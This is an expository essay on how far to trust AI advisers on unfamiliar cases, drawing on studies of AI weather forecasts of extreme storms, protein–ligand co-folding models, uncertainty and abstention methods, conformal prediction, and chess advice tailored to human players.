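Researchers can deliberately test weather models on conditions that differ from their training data and check the forecasts against what happened. These models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere's past states. FourCastNet, for example, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next to forecast days ahead.

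Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015 that excluded strong tropical cyclones, roughly Category 3 to 5. They did this by removing every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), since lower pressure means a stronger storm. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another after removing the same number of samples at random, none of which contained strong storms. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting weights. They then tested how well the models forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

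Both comparison versions forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, the forecast storms almost stopped strengthening near 988 hPa and barely got below 980. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the tropical training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. All three versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths, so someone who tested only those would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

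The model could generalise from one ocean to another. Versions trained without strong storms from just the Western Pacific, or just the North Atlantic, still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms the forecasts were about as good as the full version's. Every training set included deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics, but these didn't help the model forecast strong tropical storms. Sun and colleagues explain that those systems have a different mechanism, so their wind and pressure are related differently.

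A real storm provides similar evidence. In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, though the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm, while a third model, FuXi, forecast the storm but with less than 33 mm of rain. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute the two successes to similar storms in the training data that had brought as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. The decisive test would have been to retrain the models without the other storms, but they didn't do this because it would have cost too much. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) concludes more generally that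 a local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole globe.

This matters for the best evidence on the other side, which comes from a 2026 paper by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues. *Beyond the record* compared four AI systems with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts on the local records of 2022. Each system produces an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. Two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34% better on heat beyond the local record, and 55 to 62% better on heat at least two standard deviations beyond it. Their results for wind were mixed.

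Earlier work found that AI weather forecasts underestimated records, and that the error grew with the size of the record. Van Velthoven and colleagues object that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern. Suppose 36 °C and 40 °C are equally likely on each of many days, and a model always forecasts the average, 38 °C. If we check only the days that reached 40 °C, every forecast will be two degrees too low.

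The objection is sound, but the new results are weaker evidence about extremes than the percentages suggest. Only 28 observations fell in the furthest range for heat, some probably from the same hot spell. Much of the gain came from assigning lower probabilities to records that never happened. In that furthest range, one of the systems, WeatherNext 2, scored 61% better overall but 18% worse when the heat occurred.

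More suitable training data seems to help most. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI system FGN was better than the physics-based ensemble at locating about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models.

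### Proteins with an altered binding site

Drug designers want to know where and in what position a small molecule, called a ligand, will attach to a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. On a standard test, AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position, up from a previous best of 38%.

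Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four co-folding models on an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In separate tests, they replaced all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP with glycine, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place; with phenylalanine, which fills the binding pocket; and with amino acids of very different size and polarity. After the glycine change, all four models still placed the ATP as before. After the other two changes, most predictions kept it in or near the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

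The researchers also ran physics simulations, in which the ATP was in its pocket 61% of the time in the original enzyme, 42% after the glycine change and 0% after either of the others. The glycine result is therefore weaker evidence of an error than it seems, since the ATP might well have stayed, but the predictions for the other two changes are plainly wrong. When Masters and colleagues made the same three changes to 285 other protein-ligand pairs, AlphaFold3 left the ligand in place in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. They did not measure the loss of binding in those pairs, but it is expected from the chemistry.

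The researchers attribute this to the input of co-folding models, much of which consists of related proteins that the software looks up in databases. When a few amino acids change, the search probably returns the same related proteins, so most of the input stays the same while the right answer changes. The models did respond to some changes in the ligand. One by one, the researchers blocked the points where a sugar attaches to its enzyme, and AlphaFold3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first point was blocked.

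The same weakness appears with natural proteins, not only with artificially altered ones like these. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four models on 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell steadily as the structures became less like those in training. An older physics-based method, given the protein's true shape, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures, so the unfamiliar ones were not harder in themselves. About 75% of the ligands had a fairly close match in the training data, so an average over all the new structures mostly measures performance on familiar ones.

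The models generalised well in one large test. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested them on 489 unpublished ligands of a single coronavirus protein in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, compared with 40% for a physics-based program, and AlphaFold3 did no worse on ligands unlike any in its training data. But the protein was familiar, since public databases already held up to 326 of the team's molecules for it. When a ligand forced the protein into a different shape, AlphaFold3 usually missed the change, predicting 4 of 19 cases of one kind and none of 20 of another.

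### Novelty scores

FourCastNet's forecasts of weakening storms came with no sign that they were wrong. The most direct remedy would be a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the training cases. If the score passes a threshold, the system warns the user. Some scores use the model's uncertainty, and treat an input as new if the model spreads its probability over many answers. Others use the distance between the new input and the training inputs in the network's internal features.

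*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that uncertainty and distance are both different from novelty. A chess engine may be uncertain which of two good moves is better in a familiar position, and an uncertainty score would then raise a false alarm. The engine may also confidently rate an unfamiliar fortress at +3.00, and the score would raise no alarm. A distance score fails if its features leave out whatever makes the input new. For example, if a protein model looks up the same related proteins before and after the pocket changes, a score based on those proteins will hardly change. Li and colleagues report that larger models, more data and better estimates of uncertainty don't remove the problem. They also find that modelling the probability of the inputs directly has fundamental limits of its own.

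In the weather cases, whether a check raises an alarm depends on which data it uses for comparison. The rain in Dubai was far beyond anything in the local training data, so a local check would have raised an alarm even though the forecasts turned out to be good. A global check on pressure alone would have raised no alarm for the FourCastNet version trained without strong tropical storms, because pressures below 988 hPa were common outside the tropics.

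No score of this kind can detect a rule change that doesn't alter the input. If stalemate became a win, for example, the engine would receive the same position as input.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another method gives the same case to several models, usually trained from different random starting weights, and takes the spread of their answers as a measure of doubt. Suppose M models give the answers f₁ to f_M, their mean is f̄, and the right answer is y. Then

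(1/M) Σ (f_m − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)²

The average squared error of the models equals the squared error of their mean, which is the error they have in common, plus their spread around that mean. The user can calculate the spread without knowing the true value, but the spread doesn't show the shared error. If five engines rate a drawn fortress, whose true value is 0, at +2.9, +3.0, +3.0, +3.0 and +3.1, the spread is 0.004 and the squared error of the mean is 9.

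Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm of 2023, using models that had no strong storms in their training data. They ran five copies of the network from 51 slightly different starting conditions. In every forecast, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The copies had different random starting weights, but the same storms were missing from their training data. Using models from different developers may not solve this either. Four separately built protein models agreed that the ATP would stay where it was after the glycine change, and Stockfish's network learned from positions that Leela's network had scored.

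Forecasters also estimate probabilities from an ensemble. If 5 of its 50 forecasts break a record, they put the chance of a record at 10%. In the furthest range of heat that Van Velthoven and colleagues studied, two of the AI systems predicted records about two thirds as often as they occurred, and the other two predicted them more than twice as often as they occurred. The physics-based ensemble predicted them eight times as often. With only 28 observations, these ratios are very uncertain, but they suggest that a wide spread of forecasts can be as misleading as a narrow one.

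### Abstention and Chow's rule

An adviser can also decline to answer. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) traces the theory of abstention back to work by Chow in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the best available answer is right with probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average, so the system should

answer if p ≥ 1 − c, and abstain otherwise.

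If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should answer only when its estimated probability of being correct is at least 90%. When that estimate is the true probability, no other rule has a lower expected loss.

A real system can only estimate p from past cases. Suppose that in every position an engine estimates a 95% chance that its first choice is sound. In the blocked type the true chance is 10%, but the engine still answers under the rule, at an expected loss of 0.90 instead of 0.10. Similarly, with the altered proteins, AlphaFold3 left the ligand in its original position in 42 to 52% of the predictions it scored above 80 out of 100 for confidence, depending on the alteration. A system that withheld every prediction scored 80 or lower would still have issued these.

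Confidence scores have some value on new cases. For the coronavirus protein, a randomly chosen correct AlphaFold3 prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 76% of the time. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the cutoff that best separated right from wrong predictions was 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for another model, Protenix, so the same score can warrant different degrees of trust in different systems. Even with the best cutoffs, three of the four models sorted fewer than 75% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They sorted unfamiliar structures no worse than familiar ones.

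Better rules for abstaining may be possible. *Know When to Abstain* proposes using a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a case is among those the model gets right with how probable it is among those it gets wrong. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on image and language tasks with shifted inputs. *Learning When to Stop* concludes from earlier impossibility results that a method can guarantee accuracy on shifted inputs only if it makes assumptions about the shift or is allowed to abstain. A system that abstained on every case would meet such a guarantee, so how many cases a system answers matters as much as its accuracy on them.

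### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a chess position, the set might hold one move when the choice is clear and eight when it isn't.

The method needs a trained model and n calibration cases with known answers. For each case, it calculates a score s(x, y) for how badly the right answer y fits the model's output on the input x, such as one minus the probability the model gave to y. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets the cutoff q to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses the user will tolerate. With 99 cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the method returns the set of all answers whose score is at most q.

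The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. The set contains the right answer exactly when that score ranks in the first 90, which has a probability of 90%. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets.

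The 90% is an average over the mix of cases, like an error rate. Suppose the sets contain the right move in 95% of ordinary positions and 45% of blocked ones, and that one calibration position in ten is blocked. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If half of the player's own positions are blocked, the average falls to 70%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this effect and its opposite, in which easier cases become more common and the sets are larger than necessary.

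*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that such a shift can break the guarantee even without new images. The prediction sets met their target on ordinary test images, but missed it when the researchers resampled those images to change how common each class was.

If only the inputs have shifted, a user can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, as with error rates, but she has to know how the inputs have changed. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to estimate the loss of coverage from new cases without known answers. In a COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that where conformal prediction failed worst, the scores of the right answers had risen far above their calibration values. Such a rise would be a clear warning,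 but it can be measured only after someone has found the right answers.

### Checking new cases

Users can detect a shift more reliably by checking some of the system's answers in the new setting. If the rules have changed, one well-chosen case can be enough. In one familiar ending, White has a king and a pawn against a bare king and can force nothing better than stalemate. If stalemate now counts as a win and the engine still rates the position at 0.00, a draw, the user knows that its evaluations follow the old rules.

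Detecting a change in the mix of cases requires checking a sample. Suppose the club player checks 20 positions from her new opening, using a much longer search, or a tablebase when few enough pieces remain, and finds three errors. If the error rate were still 1%, she would find three or more in only about one in a thousand samples of this size, so she can conclude that the rate has gone up. Showing that the engine is still reliable takes far more checking. She would need about 300 positions without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%.

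## Why the strongest move can be poor advice for a human player

If the club player checked 300 positions and found no error, she would have shown that the engine picks strong moves. But its evaluations assume play at its own level, and she has to play the rest of the game herself. The best move for her depends on how she will continue, so it can differ from the engine's choice.

### Two values for one move

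Call the position on the board s and a possible move a. The move has at least two values for her:

- Q_opt(s, a) is her expected score after a if both sides then play optimally. In practice, this means at the engine's level.
- Q_H(s, a) is her expected score after a if she and an opponent of her own strength then play as they usually do.

An engine recommends the move that leads to the best result if every later move is optimal. A human player won't always find those later moves, so she may get a better result from a different move that she can follow up well.

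For the pawn push and the rook exchange, Q_opt is about 0.51 and 0.50. Now add some invented numbers for human play. After the push, she must find a quiet move six turns later. She finds it 40% of the time and then scores 0.55 on average. When she misses it, she scores 0.20, since her opponent doesn't always take advantage. The exchange leads to a simple position in which she scores 0.48. Then

Q_H(push) = 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.34
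Q_H(exchange) = 0.48

The push is 0.01 better for an engine but 0.14 worse for her. It would be better for her only if she found the quiet move more than 80% of the time.

How much advice helps also depends on what she would have played without it. If she would exchange rooks seven times in ten and push the pawn otherwise, her expected score without advice is V_H(s) = 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.44. Advice to exchange raises it by 0.04, and advice to push lowers it by 0.10. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, define the gain from advice this way, as Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s). They point out that the move with the highest Q_H is the best advice if the player gets help only once in the game. If more help will come later, Q_H is only an approximation, because she will not play the rest of the game entirely on her own. If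 she gets help on every move, the engine's move is best.

### How soon a player leaves the engine's line

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how likely a player is to find the moves in the engine's main line. If the best move is Δ centipawns better than the second best, the player finds it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is roughly the smallest difference the player can notice, set at 100 centipawns for a beginner and 10 for an expert. With a gap of 20 centipawns, the beginner finds the best move 55% of the time and the expert 88%. If every gap in a line of eight half-moves were this size, the beginner would find the whole line less than 1% of the time and the expert about 36%. In 100 games from the 2023 world rapid championship, the average for beginners corresponds to a chance of between 1 in 64 and 1 in 128.

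Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for most players. But a player is most likely to miss the best move when the second best is nearly as good, and then the mistake does little harm. The calculation therefore shows how soon a player will leave the engine's line, but not how many points the player will lose by doing so.

### Predicting human moves

Estimating how badly the strongest move may turn out for a human player requires a model of how people play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the best known of these, Maia, which predicts the moves of human players at a chosen level of skill. It is trained to match the human's move, good or bad, rather than to win. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that the latest version, Maia-3, correctly predicts 57.1% of moves in a set of online blitz games,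 compared with 51.6% for the original.

Even an ideal model would fall well short of 100% accuracy, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy figure for ignoring this variability. To estimate Q_H, a model needs the right probabilities for all the likely moves, including blunders, not just a good guess at the most likely one.

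Narayanan and colleagues built their own model by further training an existing Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess games, with the players' ratings as an input. The model outputs the probability that a human would play each move and an estimate of V_H, the result if players of those ratings finish the game.

The model's advice was tested on 100,000 positions at each of the ratings 800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. In each position, the model played out 64 games after each of three moves, which were the move the human had played, Stockfish's move and the move chosen for human play, meaning the one with the highest estimated Q_H. The move chosen for human play did better than Stockfish's at every rating, by a little over 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 at 2400. The gap shrinks because stronger players are better at following up Stockfish's move.

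In another simulation, the adviser could step in several times per game. For a player rated 800, the moves chosen for human play did better than Stockfish's as long as the adviser supplied no more than about half of the player's moves. For a player rated 2400, the limit was about 5%.

In these simulations, the same model chose the moves and played out the games, so the results show that its two outputs are consistent with each other, but not that real players would gain as much.

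### Twenty players and 600 games

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players through local chess clubs, who each played 30 blitz games against the model. Each game began just after a typical human move, Stockfish's move or the move chosen for human play, which had the highest Q_H. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the move chosen for human play than after either of the others. In the lowest group, rated 800 to 1600, it beat Stockfish's move by more than 35 percentage points. Players rated 2000 to 2400 did no better with it than with Stockfish's move.

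These gains are so large because the researchers used only positions where the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. With randomly chosen positions, they might have needed tens of thousands of games to detect a difference. The result shows that in some positions the engine's move is much worse for a weaker player, but it doesn't show how common such positions are. For ordinary positions, the best estimate is still the simulated gain of about 2 points or less.

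Choosing positions by their predicted advantage also favours those where the prediction is too high. This may explain why the advantage disappeared for the strongest group, since models of human play predict strong players less accurately. The same bias makes the result for weaker players more convincing, because their advantage remained despite it. But the lowest group had only seven players, and their opponent was the model whose mistakes the adviser could predict best. The games started after the advised move, so the study can't show whether players would have accepted the advice, or whether being given a move would have made them play worse afterwards.

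### Equal for engines, unequal for people

Millions of ordinary games provide evidence that does not depend on a model of human moves. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) selected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 rates within 10 centipawns of zero. Lichess players reached these positions 16.1 million times in the October 2025 games that Park analysed. For each position, Park calculated a skew, which is White's average score minus the score expected from the players' ratings and the time limit.

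To test whether the skews were just chance, Park randomly split the players' accounts into two groups and measured every skew in each. The replication slope measures how well the skews in one group predict those in the other, after subtracting the average for the opening. It would be 0 if the skews were noise and 1 if they carried over in full, and it was 0.69. So if White scores 4 points better in one group in a given position than in others from the same opening, White will score about 2.8 points better in the other group. Measurement noise seems to explain most of the shortfall from 1, because the slope rises to 0.94 for the most popular positions. Skews from October 2025 also predicted those of June 2026, with a slope of 0.90.

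The typical skew is just under two percentage points, but in 71 positions it was at least five percentage points in the same direction in both groups, about as much as a 50-point rating lead is worth. Differences in Stockfish's evaluation within the 10-centipawn band explain only about 2% of the variation between positions from the same opening.

These results don't show that the positions themselves cause the skew. Players choose their openings, and those who enter a particular line may have studied it while their opponents have not. The thinking times fit this explanation. In the 71 positions with large skews, players on the worse-scoring side took 67% longer over their move than those on the other side, who also moved faster than players in comparable neutral positions. The slower players may have had the harder position, or their opponents may have been repeating prepared moves. To separate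 the two explanations, researchers would have to assign players to positions at random, as Park plans to do.

A skew of two points is about twice the difference between the engine's evaluations of the club player's two moves. But if the skew comes from preparation, she can expect to benefit only if she has studied the line herself.

### One good move at the right moment

Some moves matter much more than others, so the value of advice also depends on when the player receives it. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) studied this as a question about cheating. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a 1500 rating, played each other, and a full-strength copy supplied a few of White's moves. The table gives White's average score over a million games for each condition.

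| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move at a well-chosen moment | 0.705 |
| Two moves at well-chosen moments | 0.822 |

A single superhuman move at a random moment didn't help at all. In many positions the weaker player would have chosen a good move anyway, and where the engine's move is better, the weaker player may soon lose the advantage again. (In some games the help never came, because the game ended first.)

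To choose when to supply a strong move, Keren's program compares two estimates. The first is how much the final score would rise if White got the move now and then played on alone. The second is the best gain White can expect by waiting. The program steps in when the first exceeds the second by a set margin. Both estimates depend on how the weaker player will continue, but the engine always chooses the supplied move.

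Human players would probably gain less than the weakened Stockfish, because those rated around 1500 on Lichess are worse at turning an advantage into a win. Keren therefore lowers the estimate for one well-timed move from 0.71 to 0.63. That is still a far larger gain than Narayanan and colleagues found from choosing a different move at a random moment. The two studies are not directly comparable, but they suggest that when an adviser can speak only once, the timing matters more than whether it recommends Stockfish's move or a slightly easier one.

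### Engines built for weaker partners

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built engines to play in a team with a much weaker partner. In their version of tag-team chess, a coin toss before each move decides which teammate plays it, and the two cannot consult. The weak partner was a version of Maia trained on games by players rated 1100, who are in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. The strong engine therefore has to leave positions that its partner can handle.

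The best of the new engines looks two half-moves ahead, considers who might have to make each move, and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Teamed with a weak partner, it scored 66.5% against Leela and an identical partner. In ordinary chess, it scored only 14% against Leela. Another new engine scored 0.5% against Leela alone, but its team scored about 60% in a variant where the strong partner names the type of piece and the weak partner chooses the move.

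The look-ahead engine gave away slightly more winning chance per move than Leela, 1.37 percentage points against 1.16. But its partner gave away 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. That 0.84-point difference between the partners far outweighed the 0.21-point difference between the engines.

Some of that difference came from moves that led the opposing team's weak player into mistakes. Such moves could help the club player too, but only if her opponent makes the same mistakes as the model. Hamade and colleagues did not test their engines with human partners.

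### Advice that the user only partly follows

The weak partners in tag-team chess couldn't refuse their teammate's moves, but a person can follow one recommendation and ignore the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this with a single number θ, the probability that the user follows the advice at any given step. The user's actual behaviour is then a mixture,

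actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × old policy

where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

In their simplest example, the adviser recommends leaving the user's usual path, which gains a little if the user also follows the next recommendation. But the user's old habit is harmful on the new path. With one choice of numbers, the old policy is worth 0.50 and the recommended policy 0.55, and a user who follows each recommendation with probability θ gets

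0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95)

A user who follows half of the recommendations gets 0.275, much less than a user who ignores them all. The advice helps only if θ, the rate at which the user follows it, is above 95%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which following optimal advice at that rate is worse than keeping the old policy, by an arbitrarily large amount.

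The club player could also end up worse off if she plays the engine's pawn push but, six moves later, trusts her own judgement over the quiet move it recommends. An adviser that knows θ, the rate at which she follows its advice, can recommend whatever gives the best result at that rate. Such advice can't do worse than her usual play, because the adviser can always recommend what she would have played anyway.

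Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe an example from Alibaba's warehouses, where a program recommends a box size for each order. Researchers changed the recommendation for orders where the packers were likely to overrule the program. The packers then deviated from the recommendations 19.3% less often, and packing took 4.5% less time.

### Bad habits and doubtful models

A chess coach might object that such advice teaches bad chess, because a player who is always steered towards simple positions may never learn to play difficult ones. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but neither their study nor Hamade's measured whether players learned anything.

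The force of the objection depends on what the player wants. During a game, if help is allowed, she may want the best result possible that day. When she reviews the game afterwards, she has time to learn, and knowing a move's value both for an engine and for her is more useful than knowing either alone. In the invented example, the push is worth 0.51 if an engine plays the rest of the game and 0.34 if she does. She loses the other 0.17 mostly by missing one quiet move, so that move is the one to study. Once she can find it more than 80% of the time, the push also has the higher Q_H.

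Q_H also depends on a model of the player, which may be wrong. Maia and the model of Narayanan and colleagues predict what people with a certain rating tend to do, but the club player may have her own strengths and weaknesses. According to *Matilda* (2026), fitting the original Maia to one person requires at least 5,000 of their games and improves its predictions by only 4 to 5 percentage points. A newer method, Maia4All, needs about 20 games. Following the advice may also lead her into positions that players at her level rarely reach, so the model's training data contains few examples of them.

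An engine's ordinary advice assumes that the player will continue as the engine would. For a club player, this assumption is much less accurate than a rough model based on her rating. In Hamade and colleagues' tests, a rough model was often good enough. They paired the look-ahead engine with models of 23 individual players, but gave it only the generic Maia for the nearest rating to predict its partner's moves. Its team did significantly better than Leela's with 18 of the 23, although the median score was only 53.3%, compared with 66.5% when it knew its partner exactly. The engines designed for Maia lost when their partner was a weakened Stockfish of the same strength as Maia, so a rating alone was not enough for a partner that made very different kinds of mistakes.

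A model can also predict a beginner's mistakes but make them for different reasons. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which the second version of Maia blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers could detect chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. Retraining only the network's last layer raised its share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model therefore blunders at low settings even though its internal activity encodes the threat, whereas a real beginner may not have seen it. This difference matters little for estimating Q_H, which depends only on the moves people make, but it is a reason not to use such a model to decide what to teach a player.

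If the player's strength is uncertain, guessing too high seems safer than guessing too low. Engines that Hamade and colleagues built for partners rated 1900 also did well with partners rated 1100, but those built for 1100 did not always do well with 1900. The researchers suggest that an engine designed for a weak partner plays more inferior moves to exploit weak play, and that these moves backfire when a stronger player doesn't make the expected mistakes.

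## Calculating how much weight the advice deserves

The club player rarely knows whether the engine has misjudged a position or whether she could follow up the move it recommends. But she can roughly estimate the probability of each, and use those estimates to work out when to play the engine's move instead of her own.

### A rule for disagreements

Let d be the probability that a case lies in the adviser's domain. For the club player, a case does so if the engine has the right rules, handles that kind of position well and answers the question she is asking, and if she can cope with what follows. Suppose she is sure of the first condition and gives the other three probabilities of 95%, 90% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Then d = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.5. A novelty score might help her estimate the 95% figure, but not the other two.

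Let p_in and p_out be the adviser's accuracy inside and outside the domain, where accuracy means the chance of picking the better of two candidate moves for her. Its overall accuracy is

p = d·p_in + (1 − d)·p_out

Her own accuracy is q. In an invented example, p_in = 0.98, p_out = 0.40 and q = 0.60. If d = 0.5, then p = 0.69.

She has to choose only when she and the engine disagree. If their errors are independent, the engine alone is right with probability p(1 − q), and she alone is right with probability q(1 − p). The odds that the engine is the one who is right are therefore

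p(1 − q) to q(1 − p)

In 1,000 choices of this kind, both are right 414 times and both are wrong 124 times. They disagree in the other 462, and the engine is right in 276 of those and she in 186. When they disagree, then, the odds are about 1.5 to 1 in the engine's favour.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should follow the engine whenever p is greater than q. Here that means 0.40 + 0.58d > 0.60, or d above about 0.345. She should therefore follow it even in some cases that are probably outside its domain, because the engine is 38 points better than her inside the domain and only 20 points worse outside.

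The disagreement is weak evidence that the case is outside the domain. In this example, the two disagree in 40% of cases inside the domain and 52% outside it, so a disagreement lowers d from 0.50 to 0.44. The odds formula already accounts for this, so she should enter the d she would have given before seeing the advice. Otherwise she will count the same evidence twice.

### Unequal stakes

Suppose the club player needs only a draw from the last round of a tournament. If she wrongly pushes the pawn, she may lose the game, but if she wrongly exchanges rooks, she gives up only a small advantage. Let k be the cost of wrongly following the advice divided by the cost of wrongly refusing it. She should follow if

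p(1 − q) > k · q(1 − p)

With d = 0.5 and k = 3, she should decline because 276 is less than 3 × 186, even though the engine is still more likely to be right than she is.

The table shows how certain she must be that the case is in the adviser's domain before she follows the advice. The last column gives this threshold for an adviser that never errs inside its domain.

| k | Accuracy p needed | d needed if p_in = 0.98 | d needed if p_in = 1 |
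|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.345 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.99 | never enough | 0.99 |

The stakes can also favour following the adviser. If wrongly refusing is three times as bad as wrongly following, the accuracy needed falls to 0.33. The engine's accuracy outside its domain is 0.40, which is above that threshold, so she should follow it whatever the value of d.

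### A ceiling on trust

The last two columns of the table hardly differ until k is large. An adviser can at best remove all its errors inside the domain, and its errors outside remain, so

p ≤ 1 − (1 − d)(1 − p_out)

With d = 0.5 and p_out = 0.40, the ceiling is 0.70. Replacing an engine that is right 98% of the time inside its domain with a perfect one raises the odds in its favour only from 1.48 to 1.56.

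A better estimate of d can help far more. If she becomes 90% sure that the case is in the domain, the highest possible odds rise to about 10 to 1, and at 99% they reach 110 to 1. If wrongly following the advice would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing it, she needs to be almost 99% sure of the domain, however strong the adviser is.

The ceiling matters less when p_out is high, and an adviser may well be good at cases that nobody has tested. Fischer random chess was outside Stockfish's domain until someone tested the engine on it, but a club player would still have been right to follow its moves before then. When the stakes are equal, an adviser that is better than the user even outside its domain is worth following everywhere.

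### Errors that go together

The user and the adviser may find the same cases hard. Let c be the amount by which the chance that both are right exceeds pq, its value under independence. The chance that both are wrong then rises by c as well, and the chance that only one of them is right falls by c for each. The odds in a disagreement become

p(1 − q) − c to q(1 − p) − c

In the example, c = 0.1 raises the odds from about 1.5:1 to about 2:1. Positive correlation thus strengthens the case for following the better of the two when they disagree. When the stakes are equal, the threshold for d stays the same, because the difference between the two sides is still p − q.

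Agreement, however, becomes weaker evidence that a move is right. A move that both prefer is right 77% of the time when the errors are independent, but 70% of the time when c = 0.1, barely more than the engine's 69% on its own.

The same formula covers a user whose accuracy depends on the domain. If it is q_in inside and q_out outside, then

c = d(1 − d)(p_in − p_out)(q_in − q_out)

Suppose strange positions are hard for the club player too, so that she is right 70% of the time inside the domain and 50% outside. Then c is 0.029, and the odds rise from 1.48 to 1.57. If she has studied strange positions and is right 50% of the time inside the domain and 70% outside, the odds fall to 1.42 instead. Both changes are small. Recognising which kind of position she faces would help her much more, because she could then follow the engine in one kind and her own judgment in the other.

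Ignoring correlation can lead to bad decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI recommendation already takes the key test results into account. Suppose the test makes a disease four times as likely as not, and the AI gives the same odds based on the same test. A physician who counts these as separate evidence multiplies them and gets 16 to 1, when the correct odds are still 4 to 1. If treating a healthy patient is ten times as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, the physician will wrongly decide to treat.

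Amin and colleagues model people who always make this mistake. When the person's information overlaps little with the AI's, the person still gains from the advice. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a more capable one improves them. With a large overlap, the person should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong, so showing the person the advice is never the best arrangement. These results depend on how badly people combine evidence, so a person who learns to allow for the overlap can do better.

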